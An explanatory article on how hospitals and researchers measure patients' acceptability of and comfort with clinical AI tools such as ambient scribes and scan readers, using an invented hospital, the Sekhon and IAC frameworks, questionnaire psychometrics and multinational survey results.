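# Patient acceptability and comfort as criteria for using AI in healthcare

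## AI in a patient's care and the questions patients are asked

Patient acceptability is a patient's judgement of whether a use of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare is appropriate, and patient comfort is how at ease the patient feels about it. Researchers and hospitals measure both, usually with questionnaires. A hospital can weigh the answers along with a tool's accuracy, safety and cost when it decides whether to use the tool, and on what terms.

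The managers of Eastbrook, a hospital invented for this example, plan to buy two AI tools. One examines chest CT scans and marks spots that could be lung cancer. A radiologist, the doctor who interprets scans, still reads every scan. The other tool is an ambient scribe, which records the conversation during a clinic visit and drafts the note for the doctor to correct. The supplier of the scan reader also offers a setting in which the software reports clearly normal scans by itself, and the managers have not decided whether they want it. Before they sign anything, they want to know what patients think.

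In *IAC* (informing, assessment and consent), a framework for introducing AI to patients, Okolo and González Amador (2023) imagine a similar case, in which a large American research hospital has spent $1.5 million on AI to look for brain tumours in CT scans. Most of its patients went to college and have at least read about AI. In two further cases, an eye clinic in the Philippines and a tuberculosis programme in rural Kenya, patients know little about AI or have never heard of it, so the same question can mean something different in each place.

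### The kinds of AI a patient may meet

Some hospital AI does administrative work, such as allocating beds, planning staffing, forecasting demand for medical resources and flagging possible fraud. Patients notice the effects, if at all, as a shorter wait or a bed on a different ward.

Nearly a third of physician practices in the United States use ambient scribes, AI tools that take notes during visits, according to KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?* Mara Gordon, a family physician in New Jersey, describes how she uses one in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026). She asks the patient's permission, starts an app and puts the phone on the desk. Speech recognition software tells the voices apart. After the visit, a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, turns the transcript into a medical note in the standard format. The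 drafts contain mistakes. When one of Gordon's patients did not believe a correct diagnosis of metastatic cancer, the draft recorded it as a misdiagnosis.

Decision support software analyses a patient's data and gives the clinician a warning, a likely diagnosis or a suggested treatment, which the clinician can follow or ignore. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) lists tasks for medical AI that include predicting which patients will return to hospital and watching for the onset of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

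A second reading of scans is a special case of decision support, and it is what Eastbrook has in mind. European breast screening programmes have two readers look at every mammogram, as *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) explains. Software that marks a region for the doctor to inspect has been on sale since the early 2000s, and later systems also rate how suspicious the finding is. With both, a radiologist still reads the image.

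Autonomous AI reaches a clinical result without a clinician reviewing it first. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first certification of such a system for breast screening, under European Union medical device rules. The AI reports the mammograms it classes as clearly normal without a radiologist looking at them, and all the others still go to at least one radiologist. The certificate covers only organised screening, not patients who come in with a lump. In the United States, Bracic and colleagues point to a tool cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, by itself. A technician operates the tool.

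Utah has extended AI's autonomy to treatment. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced a programme for renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions. A later pilot covers mild to moderate acne, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). The patient scans their face with an app and fills in a medical history, and the AI scores the acne and picks from eight approved treatments. Doctors check the first 100 prescriptions before they reach a pharmacy, so the service becomes autonomous only after that stage. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews the prescriptions weekly, after they are sent. In the last stage, a doctor reviews at least a tenth of them monthly.

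Chatbots and similar tools talk or write to the patient directly. The focus-group study *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* presented patients with several uses, including a chatbot that shares laboratory results and a "virtual human" that replaces the doctor in a video visit and delivers a new diagnosis. Chatbots could also help with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. According to *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedic Surgery*, using them may mean losing tone of voice, gesture and sympathetic listening.

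These uses differ in whether a patient would notice them without being told. Okolo and González Amador sort AI by how directly it comes into contact with patients, and they class image-based diagnosis and decision support as patient-facing because clinicians use them on a particular person. However, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes patients as having no direct interaction with such systems, although the resulting decision affects them. At Eastbrook, patients would see the phone on the doctor's desk, but they would see no sign of the scan reader in the scanning room. Hospitals rarely tell patients when AI contributes to a finding on a scan, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*.

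The visibility of an AI tool is a poor guide to how much it can affect a patient. Patients can see the scribe, and a doctor can correct its drafts the same day, while the hidden scan reader can influence whether someone learns that they have cancer. Hidden uses are also awkward to ask about in a survey. Many of Eastbrook's patients would first learn that scan-reading software exists from the question, so they would be forming an opinion as they answered.

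### Acceptability, comfort, trust, acceptance and consent

*Acceptability of healthcare interventions* (Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis, 2017) provides the standard definition of acceptability, which is the extent to which people who deliver or receive an intervention consider it appropriate, based on the thoughts and feelings they expect to have or have had in response to it. The paper's framework divides this judgement into seven parts.

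Comfort, a narrower criterion than acceptability, is how at ease a patient says they feel about a particular use of AI in their care. Okolo and González Amador call it "comfortability" and assess it separately from acceptability. They compare it to a pelvic examination, which can be easier for the patient with a plastic speculum than with a metal one. A patient may well think the examination is appropriate and still dislike how the doctor does it.

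According to *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, trust requires a belief that the other party is competent and dependable. Whether software can be such a party is disputed. *Development of the perceived AI–physician consistency and trust scale for cardiology* attributes to Hatherley the philosophical argument that AI may deserve reliance but never trust, because it has no benevolent motives and bears no moral responsibility. Alvarado, as described in *Beyond the algorithm*, allows at most the kind of trust that people place in a source of information. The dispute matters for surveys because a patient who reports trusting Eastbrook's scan reader might mean the software, the radiologist or the hospital that chose it.

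Acceptance is the behaviour of agreeing to an AI tool or using it in practice. Researchers often do not clearly distinguish it from acceptability. *Technology Acceptance in Mobile Health* (Nadal, Sas and Doherty, 2020) reviewed 68 publications on health apps and similar tools. Several earlier definitions place acceptability at the stage before use, but of the 51 publications that referred to acceptability, only eight dealt with that stage, and some took acceptability to mean actual usage.

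Informed consent is a patient's voluntary authorisation of care, given after disclosure and with understanding. It differs from notice, where the hospital tells patients about the AI without asking permission, and from an opt-out, where the hospital uses the AI unless the patient refuses.

One patient can answer each of the five questions differently. Suppose Ruth, who is 61 and has had a cough for two months, comes to Eastbrook for a chest scan after the scan reader is in use. A poster in the waiting room mentions the software.

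| | What the hospital could ask | Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Is it appropriate for AI to read your scan as well as a radiologist? | Yes. She thinks a second look is sensible. |
| Comfort | How at ease do you feel about it? | Uneasy. She dislikes the thought of a machine finding a cancer before any person has looked. |
| Trust | Do you believe the software is competent and dependable? | She cannot say, since nobody has told her how often it is wrong. She trusts the radiologist. |
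| Acceptance | Did the patient go ahead? | Yes. She read the poster and had the scan. |
| Consent | Did the patient authorise the AI reading? | No. Nobody asked her. |

Eastbrook would mistake Ruth for a contented patient if it counted only attendance, or for an opponent of the AI if it asked only about comfort. The managers would respond to her unease by having someone explain who reads the scan and when, but the missing authorisation would need a different response.

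In ordinary clinic speech, a question about comfort also serves as a request for permission. Gordon, in the NPR column, asks whether patients are comfortable with the scribe and starts recording if they say yes. The reader whose letter prompted the column had said yes when another doctor asked the same question, and wrote that "in hindsight I feel a little freaked out". A patient who is uneasy but willing to be recorded can't answer this question accurately with either yes or no.

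### Before and after, in words and in deeds

The letter-writer's feelings became clear only after the visit. Sekhon and colleagues account for this by distinguishing anticipated acceptability, which people judge before they receive an intervention, from experienced acceptability, which they judge from their experience of it. Researchers can ask about acceptability before, during or after delivery. During delivery, the same person's two judgements can differ. For example, a patient on a third visit with the scribe might have found it awkward so far but still expect to be happy with it once the novelty wears off.

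Satisfaction is also different, because people can only be satisfied with something they have received. This is one reason Sekhon and colleagues want researchers to assess acceptability before an intervention. Of the 43 systematic reviews they examined, only two assessed it beforehand and 17 assessed it afterwards.

Patients don't experience the scan reader directly. Ruth lies in the same scanner whether or not software will read the images. She experiences the wait, the result and whatever the staff tell her about how they reached it. Her later opinion of the tool will rest mostly on those, so a patient who receives good news quickly may approve of a reader she had no means of assessing.

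Economists also distinguish between stated preference, what people say they would choose, and revealed preference, what they choose when the choice is real. The survey by Bracic and colleagues measured stated preference. It asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI model diagnoses from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of hypothetical visits, which varied in features such as the AI's performance and the presence of a clinician, and picked the visit they would prefer from each pair. In a separate question, they rated their trust in each diagnosis. Their choices did not affect any care they received, and every visit on offer involved AI.

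Patients' actual behaviour is stronger evidence, but it also needs careful interpretation. If a patient declines the scribe, the doctor will probably go back to typing, so the patient's choice can reveal a preference about the scribe. But if Eastbrook sends every chest scan through the reader, having the scan shows only that the patient wanted a scan. Patients have even fewer options where doctors are scarce, and Okolo and González Amador suggest that the prospect of urgent care may then outweigh the need for explanations about AI. Refusal is also ambiguous. More than half of the reviews in the overview by Sekhon and colleagues measured acceptability only by behaviour such as dropping out, but some patients stop an acceptable treatment because they feel cured.

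### Why a hospital would ask

One reason to ask patients for their view is respect. They bear the consequences of a tool they did not choose, and asking treats them as people with a stake in the decision. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* says that in practice this would require that patients can know that AI is involved, choose and contest its role, and reach a human when it matters most. On that account, hospitals should tell patients what the AI does and which decisions it can influence, not just that they use it.

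Some professionals think this goes too far. In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons need permission for the type of suture they use, and what should happen if the patient demands a different one. Physicians worried about overwhelming patients and adding to paperwork. A patient advocate in the same group wanted informed consent and plain language. The suture comparison is fair for software that allocates beds, but weaker for a scan reader that may affect a cancer diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* similarly argues that not every background algorithm needs a signed form, but that patients should generally know when AI meaningfully influences diagnosis or treatment. The objection also has more force against seeking patients' permission than against seeking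 their opinions, since Eastbrook can ask 400 patients what they think of the scan reader without giving any of them a veto.

Asking patients can also give early warning of refusal. Bracic and colleagues point out that patients who distrust AI may pass up new services that depend on it, or stay away from care they already use once AI becomes part of it. The second possibility should worry Eastbrook more, because someone who avoids a chest scan over the software also loses the radiologist's reading. By surveying patients before the purchase, the managers could learn how many say they would stay away and why, although people do not always do what they say.

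Asking patients in advance can also reveal faults in the plan itself. Sekhon and colleagues recommend it partly because the answers can show which features of an intervention to change. At Eastbrook, patients might point out that nobody has decided who will telephone with a suspicious result, or ask how to stop the recording before they bring up something private. (With the scribes that KFF Health News describes, they can ask the doctor to pause it.) Patients who know about the AI can also help once it is running. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues on practical grounds that they are better placed to ask questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that would otherwise go unseen.

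Patients will catch some errors far more easily than others. Gordon warns in the NPR column that scribes can confuse "I do" with "I do not" have chest pain, and a patient knows which they said. Hardly any patient could tell that a scan reader had overlooked a small tumour. Bracic and colleagues think patients probably cannot judge medical performance for themselves, whether a doctor's or an AI's. Eastbrook's managers will have to test the reader to find out how many tumours it misses.

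## Frameworks that define acceptability and comfort

If Eastbrook asks patients whether the scan reader is acceptable, those who say yes could mean that it sounds useful, that it costs them nothing, or only that they can't think of an objection. Sekhon and colleagues divide acceptability into parts so that researchers can ask about each one. Okolo and González Amador include questions about acceptability and comfort in a procedure for telling patients about AI and seeking their consent.

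### The seven parts of acceptability

The Medical Research Council, a public funder of medical research in Britain, urged researchers to assess acceptability before the term had an agreed definition. Its 2000 guidance on complex treatments and services did not mention acceptability, and its 2015 guidance mentioned it 14 times without defining it. Sekhon and colleagues therefore examined how researchers used the word in systematic reviews, which collect and appraise the studies on a question. They included 43 reviews with "acceptability" or a related word in the title. None explicitly defined acceptability or connected it to a theory, and none stated how many patients would have to drop out before a treatment counted as unacceptable.

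They built their own framework partly from these reviews and partly from psychology. First they grouped what the reviews had measured, so that questions about how patients felt, for example, became "affective attitude". Then they searched theories of health behaviour for anything missing and added self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do what a treatment requires. They also added intervention coherence, because people may judge a treatment partly by whether they understand how it works.

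Sekhon and colleagues included intention, meaning how hard someone is willing to try, in an early version of their acceptability framework, but removed it because they expected acceptability to predict intention. If a questionnaire counted willingness to take part as a component of acceptability, a finding that acceptability predicts willingness would be true by definition. They acknowledge that their choice from so many theories was selective and open to bias, so another team might have chosen different components.

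The table lists the framework's seven parts, called constructs. The wording for perceived effectiveness follows *Advancing cluster randomised trials in children's therapy*, which lists all seven. The questions are examples for Eastbrook's patients, written on the assumption that a radiologist also reads every scan.

| Construct | What it covers | Sample question about the scan reader |
|---|---|---|
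| Affective attitude | How the person feels about taking part | How do you feel about software examining your chest scan? |
| Burden | The effort it takes to participate | How much effort would it take you to have software examine your scan? |
| Ethicality | How well the intervention fits the person's values | Is it right for a hospital to use software to look for cancer? |
| Intervention coherence | Whether the person understands the intervention and how it works | How clear is it to you what the software does and what the radiologist does? |
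| Opportunity costs | What the person must give up | Would you lose anything that matters to you if software examined your scan? |
| Perceived effectiveness | Whether the intervention seems likely to achieve its purpose | How likely is the software to help find a cancer that the radiologist would miss? |
| Self-efficacy | Confidence in being able to do what participation requires | How confident are you that you could do your part? |

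Ruth, the patient with the cough, would answer differently depending on the question. She has no moral objection, but she could not judge effectiveness unless Eastbrook published its test results, and the results might not reduce her unease.

A patient's answers about the seven constructs don't determine whether she finds an intervention acceptable overall. In *Development of a theory-informed questionnaire to assess the acceptability of healthcare interventions*, Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis (2022) turned the framework into a questionnaire and added a question about overall acceptability, because nobody knows how much each construct contributes to it. A patient might rate AI software highly on six constructs and still reject it because she thinks it wrong for software to look for cancer.

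Questions about ethics also proved harder to answer than questions about feelings. The same researchers asked 20 people to think aloud as they completed a version about the COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had trouble with the questions on feelings, effort, effectiveness or what they had to give up. But five of the ten who had already had a dose questioned the wording of an item about moral consequences, and some people had trouble with the questions on coherence and self-efficacy. The participants were Twitter users chosen because they were easy to reach, so a hospital's patients might find other questions difficult. The researchers advise piloting the questionnaire before using it.

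Researchers took up the framework quickly, and it had been cited 1,658 times by November 2024, according to *The Swedish theoretical framework of acceptability questionnaire*. They have also applied it to AI. *Exploring patient and NHS staff acceptability of artificial intelligence-supported surgical wound monitoring* used it to sort what patients and staff said in interviews.

### When the patient does nothing

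Most of the framework's definitions refer to someone who takes part in an intervention. When software examines Ruth's scan, she only has to lie still for the scan itself, which she would have to do anyway. If Eastbrook asks how much effort this takes, she will either say "none" or describe the scanner. Her answer to the self-efficacy question would be just as uninformative. Eastbrook would learn nothing about the AI from high scores on these two constructs, and they would raise any average that included them.

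Sekhon and colleagues encountered this problem in a trial at an eye clinic. One group of patients phoned a nurse when their symptoms called for an appointment, and the clinic booked appointments for the other group as usual. The second group did not have to do anything, so the researchers considered burden and self-efficacy irrelevant for them.

Eastbrook could instead ask about something patients might have to do. For example, it could ask how confident Ruth is that she could find out who read her scan or request a reading without the software. *Advancing cluster randomised trials in children's therapy* made a similar change by applying the framework, which originally dealt with the intervention itself, to the actions involved in joining a trial.

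Opportunity costs need checking before anyone leaves them out. *Immigrant parents' perspectives on children's oral health*, a Norwegian study, omitted them because parents attended the sessions while already waiting after a child's vaccination, and so gave nothing up. Ruth loses little if the software only adds a reading. But if Eastbrook turns on the setting that lets the software report clearly normal scans by itself, some patients will lose the radiologist's reading, and what they give up becomes one of the most important questions on the list.

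Acceptability is harder to assess when patients do not know that AI is involved. Wood, Frings and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence machine learning-driven outpatient appointment management*, interviewed 12 patients at an English hospital trust about software that predicts who is likely to miss an appointment and sends reminders. Most did not know the system existed. One had thought everything was "exactly the same as it's always been", and another could find no mention of AI except in a web address. All 12 found the reminders useful, but an ordinary calendar program can also send reminders, so their approval of the text messages is weak evidence that they accept the AI.

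What the patients knew also limited their ethical concerns. They talked about data security, and most were not worried. A staff member who knew that the software made predictions was concerned that it might make assumptions about people based on their postcode, colour or age. Patients who do not know about the predictions cannot raise that objection. At Eastbrook, too, questions about ethicality, coherence or effectiveness would be of little use to someone who had not heard what the scan reader does.

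### Informing, assessment and consent

The IAC framework puts disclosure first. In the informing step that Okolo and González Amador describe, the practitioner tells the patient that the equipment or software contains AI, what it is for and exactly what it will do. The practitioner then explains what data the system collects and how, where the hospital stores the data, what access the patient has to it and how others may use it outside the patient's own care. Patients should have the chance to ask questions.

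The informing step in IAC gives patients much more than a label. Wood and colleagues suggest that appointment messages could carry the line "Managed by AI technology for your convenience", which would tell patients about the AI but also what to think of it. Under IAC, someone at Eastbrook would explain to Ruth that the software marks spots on the scan, that a radiologist still reads all of it, and whether her images leave the hospital. However, the informing step does not specifically include the tool's error rate. Okolo and González Amador call for openness about capabilities and risks at the consent step, after the patient has answered the questions about acceptability and comfort.

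Those questions make up the assessment step. The practitioner can ask them aloud or on paper. There are six about acceptability, which begin "How acceptable is", and six about comfort, which begin "How comfortable are you with". Both sets cover the same subjects:

1. the practitioner using AI on the patient
2. the technology's use in the patient's treatment
3. its use in place of the practitioner
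4. its use to support the practitioner's work
5. its taking data from the patient
6. its access to the patient's health data.

The answers form a Likert scale, a set of ordered choices. The choices for acceptability are "acceptable", "slightly acceptable", "neutral", "slightly unacceptable" and "unacceptable". The comfort scale has the same five steps, from "comfortable" to "uncomfortable". Okolo and González Amador offer all this as a sample, and practitioners may use other scales.

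The third and fourth questions are the most useful for Eastbrook because they distinguish a tool that works alongside a radiologist from one that works alone, which a single question about "AI in your care" would not do. However, IAC does not cover whether patients expect the tool to work or what they would give up for it. The seven constructs cover different aspects of one use of AI, while IAC repeats the same question for several uses. A questionnaire that applied all seven constructs to each of the six IAC subjects would have 42 questions, so a hospital has to choose which to ask.

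In the consent step, the practitioner asks permission to use the AI, and the patient agrees in writing or verbally. Patients can withdraw consent at any time. If they refuse, the hospital should respect their choice and provide equivalent care without AI. Patients decide separately about their data, so Ruth could accept the scan reader but refuse to let the supplier train new software on her images.

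The framework includes no guidance on how the answers should affect what happens next. If Ruth marks "unacceptable" six times and then signs the form, the practitioner could treat the signature as final or ask her why she signed. Okolo and González Amador hope the questions will start a conversation that eases patients' worries, but they set no score at which the practitioner should stop. They also summarise the acceptability questions as asking whether the patient "accepts" that the technology will be used, which makes the assessment resemble the consent that is supposed to follow it.

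Patients may care more about the first step of IAC than the last. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 21 members of patient and family advisory councils rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, they gave 4.48 to the statement that hospitals should inform all patients about how they use AI, but only 3.33, close to neutral, to the need for an opt-out. The group was small, mostly white and highly educated, and its members already advise hospitals, so these results are only weak evidence about patients in general.

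### Three imagined settings

The IAC paper reports no trial of the framework. Its American, Philippine and Kenyan cases are hypothetical and end before any patient answers a question.

In the American research hospital, the staff know AI well and welcome it, and the hospital adopts IAC to comply with new government rules. Some of its patients are software engineers. Informing them should be fairly easy, but offering an alternative may not be. The hospital is installing the AI in the CT scanners themselves, so it would need a way to switch the software off for individual patients.

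The nurses who take the scans at the Philippine eye clinic, much like their patients, know AI only from apps such as Facebook and YouTube, so they would need to learn about the system before they could explain it. Researchers from a company's laboratory built the software, and they want to use IAC to find out whether the software could be a viable diagnostic tool. They could learn from patients' answers whether people would tolerate the tool, but not whether it recognises eye disease.

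The Kenyan programme gives community health workers a smartphone app that screens for tuberculosis. The workers have roughly a high school education and some training in simple procedures, and most of their patients have never used anything more advanced than a basic mobile phone. A charity pays for the app and trains the workers to use IAC. The promise of an equivalent without AI is hardest to keep in this setting. The equivalent might be the worker's own screening or a trip to a distant clinic, and the paper does not specify which would count.

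Okolo and González Amador acknowledge several limits of their framework. Richer institutions will find it easier to adopt AI, which could widen the gap between them and the rest. The framework does not address bias in the software, for which they recommend audits. It may also need expanding for mobile phones and wearable devices, although the Kenyan setting already depends on a phone. Both authors live in Western countries and warn that their ideas of privacy may not apply elsewhere. They add that few countries have rules for AI in healthcare that a framework like theirs could build on.

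### Whether acceptability and comfort are one thing or two

The frameworks differ on where comfort belongs. Comfort is closest to affective attitude in Sekhon and colleagues' framework, which makes it part of acceptability. Okolo and González Amador place it alongside acceptability. *Perspectives of Patients With Chronic Diseases on Future Acceptance*, a survey about AI-based home care, treats comfort with AI's role in treatment as one of the factors that determine a patient's attitude.

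Acceptability and comfort have different meanings. Okolo and González Amador intend acceptability to show whether AI fits a patient's ethical values and expectations, and comfort to show how the patient feels. But answers to their questions may not reflect this difference. A patient who answers six questions and then sees them again with "comfortable" in place of "acceptable" may repeat her answers, or she may assume that the hospital wants different ones and invent a distinction she had not felt.

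Researchers can check whether questions distinguish between constructs without recruiting patients. To develop their questionnaire, Sekhon and colleagues gave eight judges definitions of the seven constructs and 65 candidate questions. The judges rated how confident they were that each question matched each construct, on a scale from −10 to +10. The researchers rejected six questions that scored well on more than one construct. Judges could rate the 12 IAC questions against definitions of acceptability and comfort in the same way. The comfort questions would probably pass, but the acceptability questions might not, since Okolo and González Amador describe them as a mixture of feeling and thought.

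Answers from patients would be better evidence, but a difference between average comfort and average acceptability would not be enough to show that the comfort questions add information. If every patient at Eastbrook rated comfort exactly one step below acceptability, the averages would differ, but anyone could work out a patient's comfort rating from their acceptability rating. The comfort questions would add information if some patients, like Ruth, approved of the reader but felt uneasy, while others felt at ease but disapproved, and if the same people gave the same pattern of answers a few weeks later.

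Researchers can also use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* applied it to 18 questions answered by 162 people who had come to hospital for a scan. It found three groups of questions, about the usefulness and safety of AI, the loss of personal interaction, and how AI compares with doctors. People were positive about AI's usefulness and safety but worried about losing personal interaction. Their views differed by subject, with no sign of a general split between how they judged AI and how they felt about it.

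The IAC questions might show the same pattern. If patients' answers about data were correlated across the "acceptable" and "comfortable" wordings, as were their answers about replacing the practitioner, the two sets of questions would measure much the same thing. If all six comfort questions formed a group of their own, that would suggest acceptability and comfort are two attitudes. The researchers would still have to rule out the effect of printing six similar questions in a row, for instance by mixing up their order.

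An experiment could provide the most convincing evidence. Eastbrook might tell some patients how many tumours the reader misses and promise others that a doctor will phone with any bad news. If the miss rate mainly changed acceptability and the promise mainly changed comfort, the managers would have good reason to ask about both. Without such evidence, they could ask the six acceptability questions and one about comfort, followed by "Why?". This would be shorter than the full set and would let patients like Ruth explain their answers.

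### How past experience shapes the answers

Patients who have never knowingly encountered medical AI can still answer questions about it by drawing on other experiences. Richardson and colleagues (2022) studied these experiences in *A framework for examining patient attitudes regarding applications of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, using 15 focus groups with patients of a large American academic health centre. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* summarises the resulting framework as three layers. The first is a person's social context and their experiences with illness, clinicians, health technology and technology in general. These shape the second layer, beliefs about healthcare and technology, such as what a new medical device is really for. Patients then apply these beliefs to AI, which forms the third layer, their attitudes towards it, including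 whether they find it acceptable.

*Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same focus groups, reports that one participant had found serious mistakes in their medical record and doubted any AI that learned from such records. Another, who had worked in medical equipment manufacturing, said that electronics always fail eventually. Several worried that insurers would use AI's predictions to raise premiums or deny coverage. Comfort also depended on whether patients still had a choice, and many wanted to be able to opt out. A low comfort score may therefore have little to do with the software, and a hospital could sometimes raise the score by changing the terms on which it uses the software.

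The framework is based on focus groups with 87 people, held between November 2019 and February 2020. Participants' average age was 53.5, 93% were white, and nearly half had worked in healthcare or health science. None reported that AI had affected their own care. The groups met almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, and if the framework is right, using chatbots since then should have changed how patients approach medical AI. Focus groups can show which kinds of experience people draw on, but they can't establish how much each one matters or whether a good experience with one tool makes the next more acceptable.

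Even so, the framework gives interviewers a reason to ask about a patient's history. Wood and colleagues used it with the seven constructs, and their list of questions starts with the patient's experience of technology in general. At Eastbrook, two patients might both be "slightly uncomfortable" with the scan reader, one because a doctor once missed a tumour in her brother's lung and the other because criminals stole his data from a bank. The scan reader's test results might reassure her, while he would want to know where the hospital keeps his scan.

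## How a questionnaire turns attitudes into scores

Eastbrook's managers can learn from interviews why one patient distrusts the scan reader, but they also need to know how many patients feel the same way. In a questionnaire, everyone answers the same questions from a fixed set of options, and researchers can count the answers. Researchers also have much to do before and after the counting, as COMFORT, a survey of hospital patients' attitudes to AI, shows. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 13,806 patients in 74 hospitals in 43 countries, who filled in the form between February and November 2023.

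### Writing the COMFORT survey

The team started from a systematic review of 23 studies on what patients and the public think of medical AI. In January 2023 they interviewed ten patients in the radiology department of the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, letting them talk about AI unprompted before asking specific questions. A panel from seven countries, which included patient representatives, radiologists, ethicists and statisticians, then wrote 26 questions. Ten patients went through the draft with an interviewer to check that it was clear and not too long, and 100 patients in the same department completed it as a pilot.

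Six of the 26 questions cover the patient's background, such as age, health and knowledge of AI, and two cover their general opinion of AI in medicine. The other 18 form three scales of six questions each: trust in AI, AI and diagnosis, and preferences and concerns. Most have four or five ordered answers.

Patients in the survey report how much they trust AI, how positively they rate a particular use, what they would prefer and how worried they are. Despite the survey's name, none of the questions is about how comfortable patients are with AI or whether they find it acceptable, so the results are only indirect evidence about comfort.

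### Whether the questions agree with one another

A scale is reliable if it gives a patient nearly the same score again when their attitude has not changed. A single answer is a weak basis for a score because the patient may misread a word or tick the wrong box. Researchers therefore ask several questions about the same attitude and add up the answers. According to *Scale validation in applied health research*, random errors in theory increasingly cancel out with more questions.

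Cronbach's alpha estimates reliability from a single round of answers:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of questions, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to question *i* (a measure of how much patients differ on it), and σ_X² is the variance of the patients' total scores. If two questions each have a variance of 1 and their answers are unrelated, the totals have a variance of 2, and alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/2) = 0. If each patient instead gives the same answer to both, the totals have a variance of 4, and alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1.

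In the Berlin pilot, alpha was 0.94 for trust, 0.80 for AI and diagnosis, and 0.86 for preferences and concerns. *Development of a Microsoft Excel tool for applying a factor retention criterion* gives 0.70 to 0.95 as the usually acceptable range, and all three values fall within it. If the answers to each question in a scale vary equally, the average correlations between pairs of questions are about 0.72, 0.40 and 0.51 respectively, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

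The trust scale's consistency probably comes partly from repetition. Three of its questions ask how far the patient trusts AI to provide information about their health, their diagnosis and their response to therapy. The diagnosis scale is more varied. One question asks whether patients would prefer AI that misses illnesses or AI that gives false alarms. Neither answer is more favourable to AI, so it is hard to see what the question adds to a total score.

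Alpha also depends on the number of questions. With an average correlation of 0.40, six questions have an alpha of 0.80 and twelve have an alpha of 0.89, even though the individual questions are no better.

A high alpha does not prove that the questions measure a single attitude. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* describes consistency between questions as necessary but not sufficient for this. Suppose Eastbrook used the 12 questions from the IAC framework, six on acceptability and six on comfort, and answers correlated at 0.6 within each set but not at all between the sets. Acceptability and comfort would then be separate attitudes, yet alpha for all 12 questions would be 0.82.

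Specialists in psychological measurement disagree about how useful alpha is. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, defend it as a lower bound, meaning that the true reliability should be at least as high as alpha. They also discuss the criticism that alpha ignores correlated errors. For example, a tired patient who ticks "much" all the way down the page repeats the same error, and the formula treats the repetition as consistency. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* argues that alpha is usually within a few hundredths of the true reliability if the questions come close to measuring one thing. Researchers need another method to check whether the questions meet that condition.

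Busch and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers decide in advance which questions belong together and then calculate how closely the correlations implied by that grouping match those in the data. The three COMFORT scales matched the data reasonably well, with a comparative fit index of 0.956, above the team's minimum of 0.900. However, a different grouping might fit equally well, and 100 patients from one department are a small sample for 18 questions.

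*Development and validation of the Oxford Attitudes to Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Kantor, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a later questionnaire. *The AI Use in Healthcare Anxiety Scale (AI-HAS) for Adult Patients* describes another, a Turkish scale for anxiety about medical AI. The Turkish team used the answers of 369 patients to find groups of questions and those of 225 other patients to confirm them. They also asked 26 people to answer again after about 30 days. Busch and colleagues report no such retest, so their alphas show that patients answered similar questions similarly on one day, but not whether they would give the same answers a month later.

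Neither alpha nor factor analysis can establish validity, which is whether a scale measures what it is meant to measure, because both use only the patients' answers. Busch and colleagues warn that their results may partly reflect feelings about healthcare in general. For example, a patient grateful to Eastbrook's nurses might give six favourable answers about its AI, and those answers would be consistent with one another. A pilot in Berlin also could not establish that the questions mean the same in all 26 languages of the main survey. About 13% of the patients said they had never heard of AI, yet nearly all of these patients gave an opinion on its use in medicine. To test validity, researchers would need evidence other than the scores, such as patients' explanations of their answers or observations of what they later do.

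### What patients answered

Overall, 57.6% of patients had a positive view of AI in medicine, 32.6% were neutral and about 10% were negative. Support was higher for AI as a second opinion for doctors (67.9%) than for AI that analyses X-rays (59.3%) or diagnoses cancer (54.6%). Fewer patients (43.6%) trusted AI "much" or "very much" to give accurate information about their diagnosis, and another 37.7% chose "medium".

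Nearly 62% of the patients were concerned that AI would reduce contact between patients and physicians, and just as many that it could replace human doctors. Smaller majorities worried about higher costs (57.4%) and the protection of their data (53.2%). Since 57.6% were positive about AI, at least about a fifth of the patients must have been both positive and concerned about losing contact with physicians.

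One question asked patients to imagine AI that was about as accurate as doctors and to choose who should make the diagnosis.

| Who makes the diagnosis | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% |
| Both, and physicians make the final decision | 72.9% |
| Both, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| Both, and AI makes the final decision | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

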